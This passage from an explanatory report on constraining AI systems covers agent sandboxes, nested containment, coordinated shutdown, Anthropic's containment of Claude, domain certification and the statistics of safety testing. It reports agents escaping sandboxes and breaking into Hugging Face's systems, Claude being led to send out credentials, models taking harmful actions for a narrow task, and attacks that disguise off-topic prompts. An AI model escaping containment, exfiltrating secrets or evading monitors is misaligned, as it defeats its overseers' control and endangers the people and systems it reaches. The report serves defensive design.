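Current AI agents, which are language models that run software tools in a loop to achieve a goal, often break these rules. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, treat the model as an untrusted user and the software that carries out its requests as the core of an operating system. All four open-source agents they examined enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as they processed incoming text, which is rather like letting a program change its own memory limits. Security instructions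 in the model's prompt cannot replace enforcement, because later text can override them.

### What each layer restricts

Engineers usually combine several layers of isolation.

| Layer | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | The files, memory and system functions that a program can use | The core of the operating system, which all programs on the machine share |
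| Virtual machine | Everything outside a simulated computer with its own operating system | The software that runs the simulation, and any folders or devices that the user connects |
| Network limits | The outside services that a program can contact | Whatever those services let a visitor do |
| Physical disconnection | All network traffic | People and storage devices that carry data in or out |

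*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that combine some of these layers by running each task in a separate cloud sandbox, with its own copy of the files, restricted network access and a quota of computing resources. A mistake in one task then cannot contaminate another.

Network limits work best where every important effect has to pass through one point. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, covers a sandbox for web-browsing agents that checks network requests and ignores clicks and keystrokes. An agent cannot change anything on a website's servers without sending a request, so the sandbox only has to check requests.

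Isolation adds overhead. In one design the survey covers, separating an agent's third-party components added less than 30% on most of the queries tested. Another design can save and restore an agent's state within a few milliseconds, which makes it practical to undo mistakes. It can undo only what happened inside the sandbox, so it could restore a deleted file but not recall a sent email.

### Speed caps, fences and shadow mode

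Physical systems also need physical limits, such as a cap on speed. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the delivery vehicle carries a twenty-fifth as much energy at 10 km/h as at 50 km/h. The cap has to cover every way of gaining speed. A limiter that only cut the motor's power would let the vehicle exceed the cap down a steep hill, so it must control the brakes as well.

A fence limits where a vehicle can go. A warehouse robot in a cage cannot reach the public even if its navigation fails completely, though it can still injure a technician inside the cage. Many outdoor vehicles have only a virtual fence, a line on a map that software compares with the vehicle's satellite position. A delivery vehicle travelling at 10 km/h needs about 2.7 m to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s² after a half-second delay. If its satellite position may be wrong by 5 m, engineers have to draw the line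 nearly 8 m inside the real limit.

Restricting a physical system can also cause harm. A vehicle limited to 10 km/h on a 50 km/h street may cause a rear-end collision. Doing nothing is one of the permitted sequences in $A$, but it may cause great harm when the system is a drug pump or an airliner. Designers therefore have to make sure that a safe action is always available, which is rarely a concern with software that writes spreadsheets.

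In shadow mode, the system receives live inputs and computes decisions without executing them. *RAI Sandbox*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends a similar arrangement for an unverified vision component, which runs in isolation so that it cannot affect the whole system's output. The duplicate environment needs extra hardware or slows the system down.

The delivery company could install its network in a vehicle with a human driver and record every moment when the network would have braked but the driver did not. The network's decisions could not hurt anyone, but the comparison would cover only the situations that the driver got into. If the network's steering would have let the vehicle drift towards the kerb, the driver's steering would still keep the next camera image centred, so engineers would never see how the network handled its own mistake.

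### Every permitted output is part of the boundary

A system with no outputs could do no harm outside its sandbox, but nobody could use it. A usable system needs some output channel, even if it is only a screen, and anything that passes through that channel can have effects outside the sandbox. For example, an engineer might copy code from the screen into a bank's payment software, where it would run outside the sandbox.

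Narrow channels are easier to control. A system that can answer only yes or no conveys one bit per question. A sandbox around an AI system that proves theorems could release only proofs that a proof checker accepts. Neither arrangement would suit an agent that has to write software or book travel.

Each tool an agent can use adds to the boundary of its sandbox. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. It describes an agent whose permissions specified which booking function it could call, but not whose reservations it could change. CoSAI recommends tying every action to a particular user, resource and condition. Each time one agent delegates work to another, it should pass on less authority than it has.

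### An agent's permissions, worked through

Pirch and colleagues use the example of an agent that has to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. Suppose a company approves an agent for this task alone. Its sandbox lets the agent contact one weather service, create and edit files in one folder, and reply to the user who made the request. It blocks everything else. The table shows how the sandbox would treat some actions the agent might attempt.

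| Action | Part of the approved task? | Permitted by the sandbox? |
|---|---|---|
| Write next week's forecast into a new spreadsheet | Yes | Yes |
| Check the user's calendar to find out which city to look up | Yes | No |
| Email the spreadsheet to a supplier | No | No |
| Fill a spreadsheet with doses of medicine | No | Yes |
| Empty last month's spreadsheet to tidy up | No | Yes |

The sandbox blocked the email, as intended. The agent can tell the user that the file is ready, and the user can decide whether to send it. The drawback of least privilege here is that the agent can't access the calendar, so the user has to name the city.

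The medicine doses are the hardest case. Writing a dose into a cell requires the same permission as writing a temperature, so a sandbox that controls files and connections cannot allow one and block the other. Because the sandbox limits actions rather than tasks, the company needs another control to keep the agent to the task it approved, such as a monitor that checks what the agent writes. The emptied spreadsheet is easier to deal with, because the company can make old files read-only or keep copies outside the sandbox.

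The agent could also leak information through its requests to the weather service. If it composes them itself, it can put any text in the city field, much as Lampson's program could hide information in a bill. Instead, the agent could pick from a list of the company's 16 offices, and software outside the sandbox could fill in the field. Each request would then convey at most four bits, apart from anything conveyed by its timing. If the user picked the office, the field would convey nothing from the agent.

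### Nested containment and coordinated shutdown

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) presents an architecture for testing agents before release. Such tests are hard to contain because an agent that fails at first may plan again, try another tool or look for an unexpected route to its goal, and because evaluators sometimes deliberately relax safeguards to see what the agent does without them. Once an agent is in ordinary service, Lu would keep all the safety controls active.

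Lu therefore puts the sandbox inside an outer boundary that is enforced separately. The agents, their tools and their data are in the inner sandbox. The controls, monitors and records are between the two boundaries, where the agents cannot change them. Evaluators can also put a simulated outside system there and watch what an agent does if it reaches that system. They may let the test continue after an agent crosses the inner boundary, but must stop the test if the agent threatens the outer boundary or reaches an agreed limit, or if they can no longer monitor it adequately.

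The outer boundary adds little protection if it depends on the same components as the inner one. Suppose each boundary fails in one test in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in only one test in 10,000. If both boundaries rely on the same login server, they may fail together almost as often as either fails alone. These figures are also unreliable when an agent keeps searching for a way through, because its attempts are not random.

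An independent verifier checks that each control works. If a network control should block the public internet, the verifier checks a separate traffic record to see whether the control stopped a test connection. The verifier repeats the check whenever a change in the environment could affect the control. Neither the agents nor the control can alter the record or the criteria for passing the check.

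Lu adds supervisors, human or AI, who assess the likely consequences of proposed actions from different perspectives. The monitor sends its findings to the evaluators but never to the agent, which might otherwise learn what the evaluators are looking for.

Stopping the agent may not stop its work. It may have delegated tasks to other agents, scheduled a job for the following night or started a program that runs independently. A coordinated shutdown has four main parts:

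1. During the test, the environment keeps protected records of everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and of the permissions involved.
2. When a stopping condition occurs, the shutdown controller uses the records to find all the related work.
3. It cancels running and pending tasks and disables schedules.
4. It revokes the access that the tasks were using.

The order of shutdown steps can matter. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The controller has to disable that task before it stops the agent. Shutdown cannot reliably reverse effects outside the evaluators' control, such as changes to another organisation's computers.

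These controls can be much simpler than the agents they restrain. A network rule can block the public internet regardless of how an agent plans to complete its task. Lu calls this "solve-verify asymmetry", meaning that checking a specific safety condition can be easier than solving the original task. For example, the delivery vehicle needs a sophisticated neural network to drive through traffic, but only a wheel sensor to check its speed.

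The argument does not extend to every safety property, as Lu acknowledges. Finding a subtle flaw in a long program can be harder than writing the program, and some properties have no general method of checking. The argument also applies to only one named condition at a time. Such a condition can be easy to check, but the check gives no information about threats that nobody has listed. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that a secure system has to prevent all unauthorised use, and that proving this would require showing that someone had anticipated every possible threat.

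### Containment in Anthropic's products

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its own sandboxes in *How we contain Claude across products* in May 2026. The document separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do, which the company calls the "blast radius". Better training has reduced the likelihood, but the potential damage grows as models gain abilities and access.

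Claude Code, a coding agent, at first asked users for permission before changing files, running commands or using the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent read files and write in its workspace, but denies network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%.

The company uses different isolation for different users:

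- The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The code cannot reach the user's files, which keeps the blast radius small but limits how useful the agent can be.
- Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer in a process sandbox. Anthropic expects programmers to understand most of the commands they approve.
- Claude Cowork, for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders its user has selected. The user's passwords and access keys stay outside. Anthropic does not expect these users to judge technical commands, so the boundary is always on.

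An internal exercise showed why Anthropic does not rely on the model's judgement. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude instructions that included sending secret credentials outside the company, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from a legitimate user, so a filter for suspicious requests had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would work in such a case.

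Anthropic also uses a classifier that checks an agent's actions before they run and stops about 83% of those that go beyond what the user wanted. If an agent attempted ten such actions over a long project, and the classifier's mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be about 84%. For this reason, Anthropic treats the classifier as an addition to a sandbox.

Files once left Claude Cowork through an approved connection even though the sandbox enforced its rules correctly. Anthropic now treats approving a destination as allowing the use of every function available there. It found that widely used isolation software held up, while the parts it had built itself sometimes failed. Isolation also shut out the security software that customers use to monitor their computers. Customers can retrieve logs afterwards, but logs do not replace live monitoring.

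### Whether a sandbox is enough for a capable agent

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI agents bypassed restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In tests with deliberately weakened sandboxes, recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Specialists disagree about whether better engineering can solve the problem or whether capable agents have exposed a limit of sandboxing itself.

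Several incidents support the engineering view. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, distinguishes boundaries that agents defeated from boundaries that people had configured wrongly, and attributes incidents involving Anthropic's and Google's models to unintended internet access. Raftari wants operators to verify the boundary while the agent runs, because a check beforehand can miss later changes. Pirch and colleagues also think established operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses they found, although they consider some agent capabilities insecure by design.

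Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Correct configuration would have kept the models off the internet, but it would not have fixed either fault.

Others doubt that fixing configurations will be enough. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which concluded from its work with GPT 5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills because it has too many features the agent could exploit. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents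 become more capable.

This need not contradict Anthropic's experience that standard isolation software held up. Anthropic was describing failures in its products up to May, while Trail of Bits was concerned with a model that is good at finding security flaws. A virtual machine can be dependable in those products but inadequate for containing such a model.

Engineers may fix every flaw they know about in a sandbox and still have reason to worry about unknown ones. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that nobody could reliably estimate how long an attacker would take to find an error in a protection mechanism. Large numbers of agents shorten the search. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is about 63%. Patching that flaw helps, but the agents can search for others in the same way.

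The dispute hardly matters for narrow systems. The delivery vehicle's network turns camera images into steering and speed commands, and it cannot search for a way around its speed limiter. The limiter can still fail, but engineers can test it against known causes of failure, such as a worn sensor or a steep hill.

A sandbox for a capable agent has its own operating domain, defined partly by the agent's abilities. Evidence that the sandbox contained one model does not automatically apply to a more capable model, or to the same model with a new tool. A developer could state which version of the sandbox it tested, with which tools and against what level of hacking skill, and repeat the tests whenever any of these changed. The developer can also keep things such as credentials out of the sandbox, since, as Anthropic notes, credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever the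 agent does.

Charnock and colleagues want outside assessors to check such restrictions from within AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. The assessors would examine the limits a developer places on its internal agents and whether the agents can bypass them. They would do this continuously because models and infrastructure change quickly. In a three-week pilot in March 2026, one employee of the evaluation organisation METR tested part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

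## Setting a domain for a general-purpose language model

The delivery vehicle's domain is defined by measurable quantities, such as speed and rainfall. A language model takes text as input, which has no equivalent quantities. Engineers can count the words in the text or read the thousands of numbers it produces inside the network, but nobody can write down a range of those numbers that means "questions about health".

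Users also choose the model's input. A user can try a thousand wordings until one causes a failure, whereas the rain in front of a camera isn't chosen to mislead it. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to what a determined user can make the model do.

A general-purpose language model is built for many tasks, and its training text covers subjects such as poetry, chemistry and tax law. If the model is deployed as a health chatbot, a request for help with tax fraud is out of domain but resembles its training data. A monitor that looks for inputs unlike the training data would therefore not flag the request.

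### Who declares the domain

In March 2023 Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits proposed that AI systems of every kind should have an operating domain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* replaces the road engineer's scenery and weather with five headings:

- the application, such as health or finance
- the people involved, including users, people whose data the system uses, and anyone meant to oversee it
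- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as a sensor, the training data or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as age or disability
- assets at risk, such as data, money and computing power

These headings help an assessor search for hazards, but they don't set measurable limits. For example, a monitor cannot measure "human health", and the label leaves unclear whether a chatbot may answer a question about a dog's medicine.

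A developer could reply that a general-purpose model has no operating domain until someone deploys it for a purpose. Khlaaf's proposal largely allows for this, since it calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The deployer would then have to define the domain, which is difficult in practice. A hospital that builds a chatbot on someone else's model, for example, knows its patients and its purpose but may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

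Some evidence suggests that approval has to be specific to a use. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven small models that stated their confidence with each answer, in a system that passed low-confidence questions to a person. For each model and task, Shen used 200 sample questions to look for a confidence threshold that would keep errors among the remaining answers below 20%, with 95% certainty. Shen found such a threshold for Qwen2.5-7B on school science questions but not on questions built around popular misconceptions. Across all 22 combinations of model and task, only three had one that met this standard.

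### Domains set by instruction or training

Deployers usually set a domain through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma et al., 2025) tested how well this works using system prompts for 21 assistants, each with a role, lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, and a standard reply for anything out of scope. The study then asked the assistants factual exam questions unrelated to their roles. In a harder version, another language model rewrote each question to look like a normal request without changing the answer.

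On average, three of the larger models refused 88% of the plain questions but only 17% of the disguised ones. One of them, Llama-3.3, accepted nearly every valid request but refused only 4% of the disguised questions. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 76% of the disguised questions but also 27% of valid requests. Pointing the models back to their instructions helped, though Lei and colleagues call this only a first step. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score differently.

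Deployers can also train the restriction into the model. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) found in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* that ordinary fine-tuning worked best when they had varied examples of requests to refuse, but a method called Circuit Breakers did better when they had only a few kinds. Circuit Breakers changes the model's internal activity on unwanted requests so much that the model can no longer answer them normally. In one set of tests, which used kinds of irrelevant requests left out of training, the model refused 42% of requests with only a system prompt, and Circuit Breakers raised this to 79%.

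All these figures describe the requests that the researchers happened to try. An attacker can invent new ones.

### How a domain certificate works

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduces VALID, a method for proving a limit that holds for every possible prompt. VALID examines the response because the attacker controls the prompt. The paper calls the proved limit a domain certificate.

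The deployer first sorts all possible responses into three groups. The target set $T$ contains the responses the system is meant to give, such as answers to health questions. The forbidden set $F$ contains out-of-domain responses that are worth guarding against. Everything else is out of domain but harmless, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times.

Emde and colleagues suggest deciding what belongs in $F$ by asking whether anyone would be motivated to extract the response and whether it could hurt someone. Instructions for tax fraud belong there on both counts. A love poem hurts nobody, but a deployer might still forbid it because thousands of people asking for free poems would increase its computing bill.

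The method uses a capable general-purpose model, $L$, and a much smaller guide model, $G$, which the deployer trains from scratch on in-domain text alone. Both assign a probability to any response $y$ by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. $L$ calculates this probability given the user's prompt $x$, but $G$ never receives the prompt, so its probability $G(y)$ depends only on the response.

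For each prompt, the system works as follows:

1. $L$ writes a response $y$ that is $N$ tokens long.
2. The system calculates $L(y|x)$ and $G(y)$.
3. It releases the response if
$$\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)} \le kN,$$
where $k$ is a strictness setting that the deployer chooses. A lower $k$ is stricter.
4. Otherwise it discards the response and tries again, up to $T_{\max}$ times, and then declines to answer.

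The limit scales with $N$ because the gap between the two models' probabilities grows with every token, even for good answers. With a fixed limit, the system would reject long answers because of their length.

### Why no prompt can break the bound

Let $M(y|x)$ be the probability that the whole system releases the response $y$. Emde and colleagues prove that, for every prompt $x$,

$$M(y|x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T_{\max} \cdot G(y).$$

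On any one try, $L$ produces $y$ with probability $L(y|x)$. If $y$ fails the test in step 3, the system never releases it for that prompt. If $y$ passes, the test ensures that $L(y|x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. Summing over at most $T_{\max}$ tries gives the bound. The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so changing the prompt cannot raise the bound.

Attacks on language models normally work by raising the probability of the response the attacker wants. But here, a prompt such as "Repeat after me", followed by the forbidden text, raises $L(y|x)$ without changing $G(y)$, so the response fails the test. The attacker's best hope is a prompt that makes the response just unlikely enough to pass.

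Take a forbidden response of ten tokens, with $k = 2$ and a single try. Suppose that $L$ gives each token a probability of 0.1 and $G$ gives each one 0.01. Without the filter, the response appears with probability $0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$. The bound is

$$2^{20} \times 0.01^{10} \approx 10^{6} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{-14},$$

which is ten thousand times lower. For this particular prompt the system never releases the response at all, because the logarithm in the test is about 33 and the limit is 20. The figure of $10^{-14}$ covers every other prompt that someone might try.

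Now suppose $G$ gives each token of a valid answer a probability of 0.05. The logarithm is exactly 10, so the answer passes the filter, and its bound of about $10^{-7}$ is well above its unfiltered probability of $10^{-10}$.

The bound is much weaker for short responses. In the forbidden example, each token multiplies the bound by $2^2 \times 0.01 = 0.04$, so a one-token reply such as "Yes" would have a bound of 4%. The guide does not see the prompt, so it could not identify which question the reply answered.

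### What the certificate costs

Emde and colleagues tried the method on three domains.

| Domain | Main model | Size of guide | Off-topic text for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, a reading test, an old Bible |
| Computer-science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109 million | Newsgroup posts on other subjects, plus the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Questions and answers on other subjects |

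The value of $k$ was first set so that the filter rejected 10% of valid text. At this value, 95% of the off-topic samples in all three domains had a bound below $10^{-10}$. For 99% of the off-topic samples in the medical experiment, the bound was at least a million times lower than the unfiltered model's probability of giving the same response to an ordinary prompt.

Those samples came from existing collections. The results were more uneven for responses that the main model had written itself, which are closer to real use. With the same 10% of valid answers rejected, the median bound was still lower than the unfiltered probability by a factor of $10^{33}$. But for a tenth of the responses, the bound was at least $10^{8}$ times higher than the unfiltered probability, so the certificate gave no useful guarantee for them.

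A deployer would more likely start from a required limit and ask what it costs. In the medical experiment, holding every off-topic sample to a bound of $10^{-5}$ meant rejecting 15% of valid responses. The researchers also ran a standard medical test, counting an answer as correct only if the model chose it and the filter let the full answer through:

| Required bound | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
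| $10^{-5}$ | 66.7% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 47.7% |

The model's knowledge was the same in each row. All the lost marks are correct answers that the filter withheld.

Allowing the model five tries at an answer roughly halved the share of valid requests refused at most settings, and made the bound only five times weaker. But each extra try takes computing time, and retrying doesn't help if the model gives nearly the same answer each time.

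The guide could not replace the general model. On an artificial sorting task, a small model trained like the guide produced valid output 60% to 67% of the time, compared with over 91% for the general model. But the guide only has to recognise the domain well enough to reject anything outside it. Training the medical guide took about two hours on eight high-end processors.

### What the certificate leaves out

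The bound applies to one exact response at a time. For a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate a forbidden response about once a year, Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about $10^{-9}$, which is enough for any single forbidden text. But an explanation of tax fraud in which 20 words each have one synonym exists in about a million versions. If each version has a bound of $10^{-9}$, their combined bound is $10^{-3}$, which would permit one of them every 100 seconds. The real rate may be far lower, but the certificate does not prove it. The deployer could in principle add up the bounds for everything in $F$, but $F$ is too large to list and nobody can describe it exactly.

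The same problem affects the claim that every forbidden response is below some limit. The formula is exact for any given response, but finding the highest bound in $F$ would require checking every response in it. Emde and colleagues check a finite sample instead. For the medical domain, they used answers to general-knowledge questions and removed some ambiguous ones. Answers about geography are weak evidence of how the guide would score instructions for making a poison, which share a lot of vocabulary with medicine.

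Harmful answers inside the domain also pass. The guide captures meaning only to a limited extent, and a sentence recommending ten times the right dose looks much like one recommending the right dose. Emde and colleagues say their method probably cannot align a model, only "shush" it. The guide also never receives the prompt, so it can approve a response that suits a different question. For example, a tax chatbot's guide could approve "Once a year" as an answer to how often to shower, because it is a sensible answer to how often to file a return.

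*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, fixing one prompt and bounding the total probability that the model's output will be harmful. Its main contribution is a way to calculate lower bounds, even when harm is extremely rare. A lower bound can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe. A deployer would like an upper bound that covers all prompts and all forbidden responses together, but neither method provides one.

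### Filtering requests before the model answers

VALID has to generate a response before it can reject it. Two filters published in 2026 examine the model's internal activity as it processes the request, which takes less computation.

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with examples of supported and unsupported requests. It finds the network layer whose activity best separates the two groups and fits a weighted sum of that activity as a score. It then sets the rejection threshold using $M$ held-back supported requests, much like the threshold for the aircraft boundary computed from recorded data. If the deployer is willing to refuse a share $\varepsilon$ of supported requests, the probability of refusing a future one is at most $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$, or 5.1% with 999 held-back requests and a 5% allowance. Like the aircraft guarantee, this one does not limit how many unsupported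 requests get through.

SCOPE also keeps a running score of the evidence that a whole stream of requests is off topic. Suppose valid traffic triggers a rejection at most 5% of the time, and the designers want to detect streams that trigger one half the time. The score starts at 1. Each rejection multiplies it by $0.5/0.05 = 10$, and each acceptance by $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.53$. The chance that valid traffic ever pushes the score to 20 is at most 5%, however long the system runs. If the first two requests are rejected, the score reaches 100, which is good evidence that the traffic has changed but doesn't show which requests are off topic.

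The filter worked well when the topics were far apart. In one test, it rejected 94% of banking requests sent to a travel assistant. Results were mixed when the topics were closer. On a collection of bank customers' enquiries, the SCOPE score, used with an older Llama model, ranked an unsupported enquiry as more suspicious than a supported one 96% of the time. In a separate test that split the same collection into 38 supported and 39 unsupported kinds of enquiry, the figure was 45%, slightly worse than guessing, and the filter rejected only 4% of the unsupported enquiries.

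Li and colleagues also had a language model reword supported requests without changing what the customer wanted. SCOPE's usual score rejected 13% of them. An alternative score, based on distance from typical supported requests, rejected all of them. The rewording was easy to detect but irrelevant to whether the bank should help.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a way to detect out-of-domain text without examples of unsupported requests. The method uses sparse autoencoders, which convert a layer's activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features have readable labels, such as "terms related to acquisitions". The method keeps the ten strongest features at each layer and counts how often each feature in one layer occurs with each feature in the next across in-domain text. It treats a new text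 as suspicious if its feature combinations were rare in the in-domain text.

They compared this feature method with a ratio test much like VALID's, which uses an ordinary model and a version fine-tuned on the domain. The ratio test was better on distant topics. When the domain was newsgroup posts, the feature method could catch 95% of film reviews only by also flagging 62% of valid posts with a small model and 34% with a larger one. The ratio test flagged under 2% with either model. The feature method did better on four categories of news story, which are all written in a similar style. With the small model, it ranked an out-of-category story as more suspicious than an in-category one 88% to 98% of the time, depending on the category, against 73% to 82% for the ratio test.

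Shaheen and Mendelson's method did badly on a collection of 150 narrow kinds of request. With the small model, catching 95% of unsupported requests meant also flagging 83% of valid ones. They think the features are coarser than the categories. Unlike SCOPE, the method has no guarantee about errors.

The readable features did help explain some mistakes. With business news as the domain, the technology stories that the filter let through were mostly about company earnings, such as one on Intel's higher profits. A careful editor might also have filed them under business. A filter can't be more precise than the category it enforces, and a bank that wants a chatbot to explain card fees but not handle disputed payments needs a very precisely defined category.

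### Topics and actions

The boundary of a domain is easier to set for an agent, because the deployer can state which actions it may take. Suppose a shop deploys an agent to handle returns. A domain defined by topic would include a customer's request for a refund on someone else's order, even though granting it would be theft. It would exclude a request to translate a poem, which would cost the shop a fraction of a penny to fulfil.

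An agent also has to read text on subjects its deployer never planned for. A customer may explain that a parcel arrived late because of a funeral, or send a photograph of a damaged chemistry set. A strict topic filter would hinder the agent's work without protecting the shop's money.

The shop could write the domain as a table of actions instead:

| Action | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Look up an order | Orders of the signed-in customer |
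| Issue a refund | Up to €50, once per order, to the original card |
| Send a message | To the signed-in customer |
| Anything else | No |

This resembles the delivery vehicle's table. Each row has values that ordinary software can check, such as an amount or an account number, with the same result however the customer words the request. The sandbox described in the previous section can therefore enforce the table.

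Existing tests mix the two kinds of domain. The assistants that Lei and colleagues built had to refuse off-topic questions, but their instructions also forbade actions such as processing transactions. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) concentrates on actions. It has a language model grade each agent on whether it called the right tools (30% of the score), avoided other tools (30%), kept to its resource limits (20%) and avoided needless repetition (20%). This score is useful for comparing agents but too lenient for testing a boundary, because an agent that made one forbidden payment and did everything else perfectly could still score 70%.

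A domain cannot always be defined by actions instead of topics. A health chatbot's only action is to send text to the person who asked, so a table of permitted actions would allow anything it could write. The table also stops being useful if one row is too broad, such as a permission to "run code", which covers nearly anything a computer can do.

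## What testing and proof can establish inside a domain

The shop's table of permitted actions limits what its agent can do, but within those limits the agent could still refund goods that a customer never returned. An authority therefore needs both a clear boundary around a system's domain and evidence about how the system behaves inside it. Testing provides evidence from a sample of cases. Mathematical proof can cover every case in a stated set, but only if engineers can describe the system, the set and the desired behaviour exactly.

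### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it completes $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean record of $n$ trials, engineers can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of $p$ that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

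If the delivery vehicle completes 3,000 trips without a collision, for example, its maker can claim a collision rate of at most about one in 1,000 trips. To claim a rate of at most about one in 10,000, the maker would need 30,000 trips without a collision.

Airliners need far stronger evidence. The usual limit on catastrophic failures is $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, and demonstrating it by this rule would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The limit is reasonable given the size of fleets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that if one critical system just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft probably has many critical systems, which would raise the fleet's overall risk.

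Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If a system just met that target, engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure. Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. They extrapolated from one program's test record that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before it met the target, and that finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years.

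Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. If the observer starts with no opinion and the system runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will last another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. A stronger conclusion requires other evidence, such as the maker's record with similar products, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that such evidence is usually strong enough for complex software.

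Systems that act rarely are easier to test, because engineers can feed them inputs much faster than the inputs would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli's flight controller receives ten inputs a second. If a system received only one a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the average testing time before a failure would fall from over a million years to 16 days for the same reliability target. A fallback that takes over once a month may therefore be much easier to test than the system it replaces, although simulating a whole takeover would take longer than a tenth of a second.

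### Waymo's 271 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars were safe. They started from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the company would have to observe about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

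Waymo has since covered almost that distance, mostly by running a commercial service. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance, its cars had 841 fewer crashes that injured someone (82% fewer) and 55 fewer that killed or seriously injured someone (95% fewer). The comparison counts injuries to anyone in the crash, whoever was at fault, and adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

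An outside study reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, estimated that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, based on about 50 million miles. Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two results could both be right, because the IIHS data end in 2024 and include crashes in which nobody was hurt.

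These figures are strong evidence that, on average, Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where both operate. They are not enough to show whether the cars also cause fewer deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. For this reason, Waymo does not report deaths separately.

The evidence also covers a limited range of conditions, since the comparison excludes freeways and none of the cities gets much snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo cannot adjust it for the time of day. Waymo treats this record as separate from its decision about whether a new software release is safe enough, which it makes through its safety case.

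An average can also hide a dangerous condition. If one mile in a million involved a flooded road, Waymo's total would include about 271 flooded miles, and even no failures on them would only put an upper limit of about 1.1% on the failure rate per flooded mile. Waymo's fleet injured few people overall, but it also drove into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes.

### When use differs from the tests

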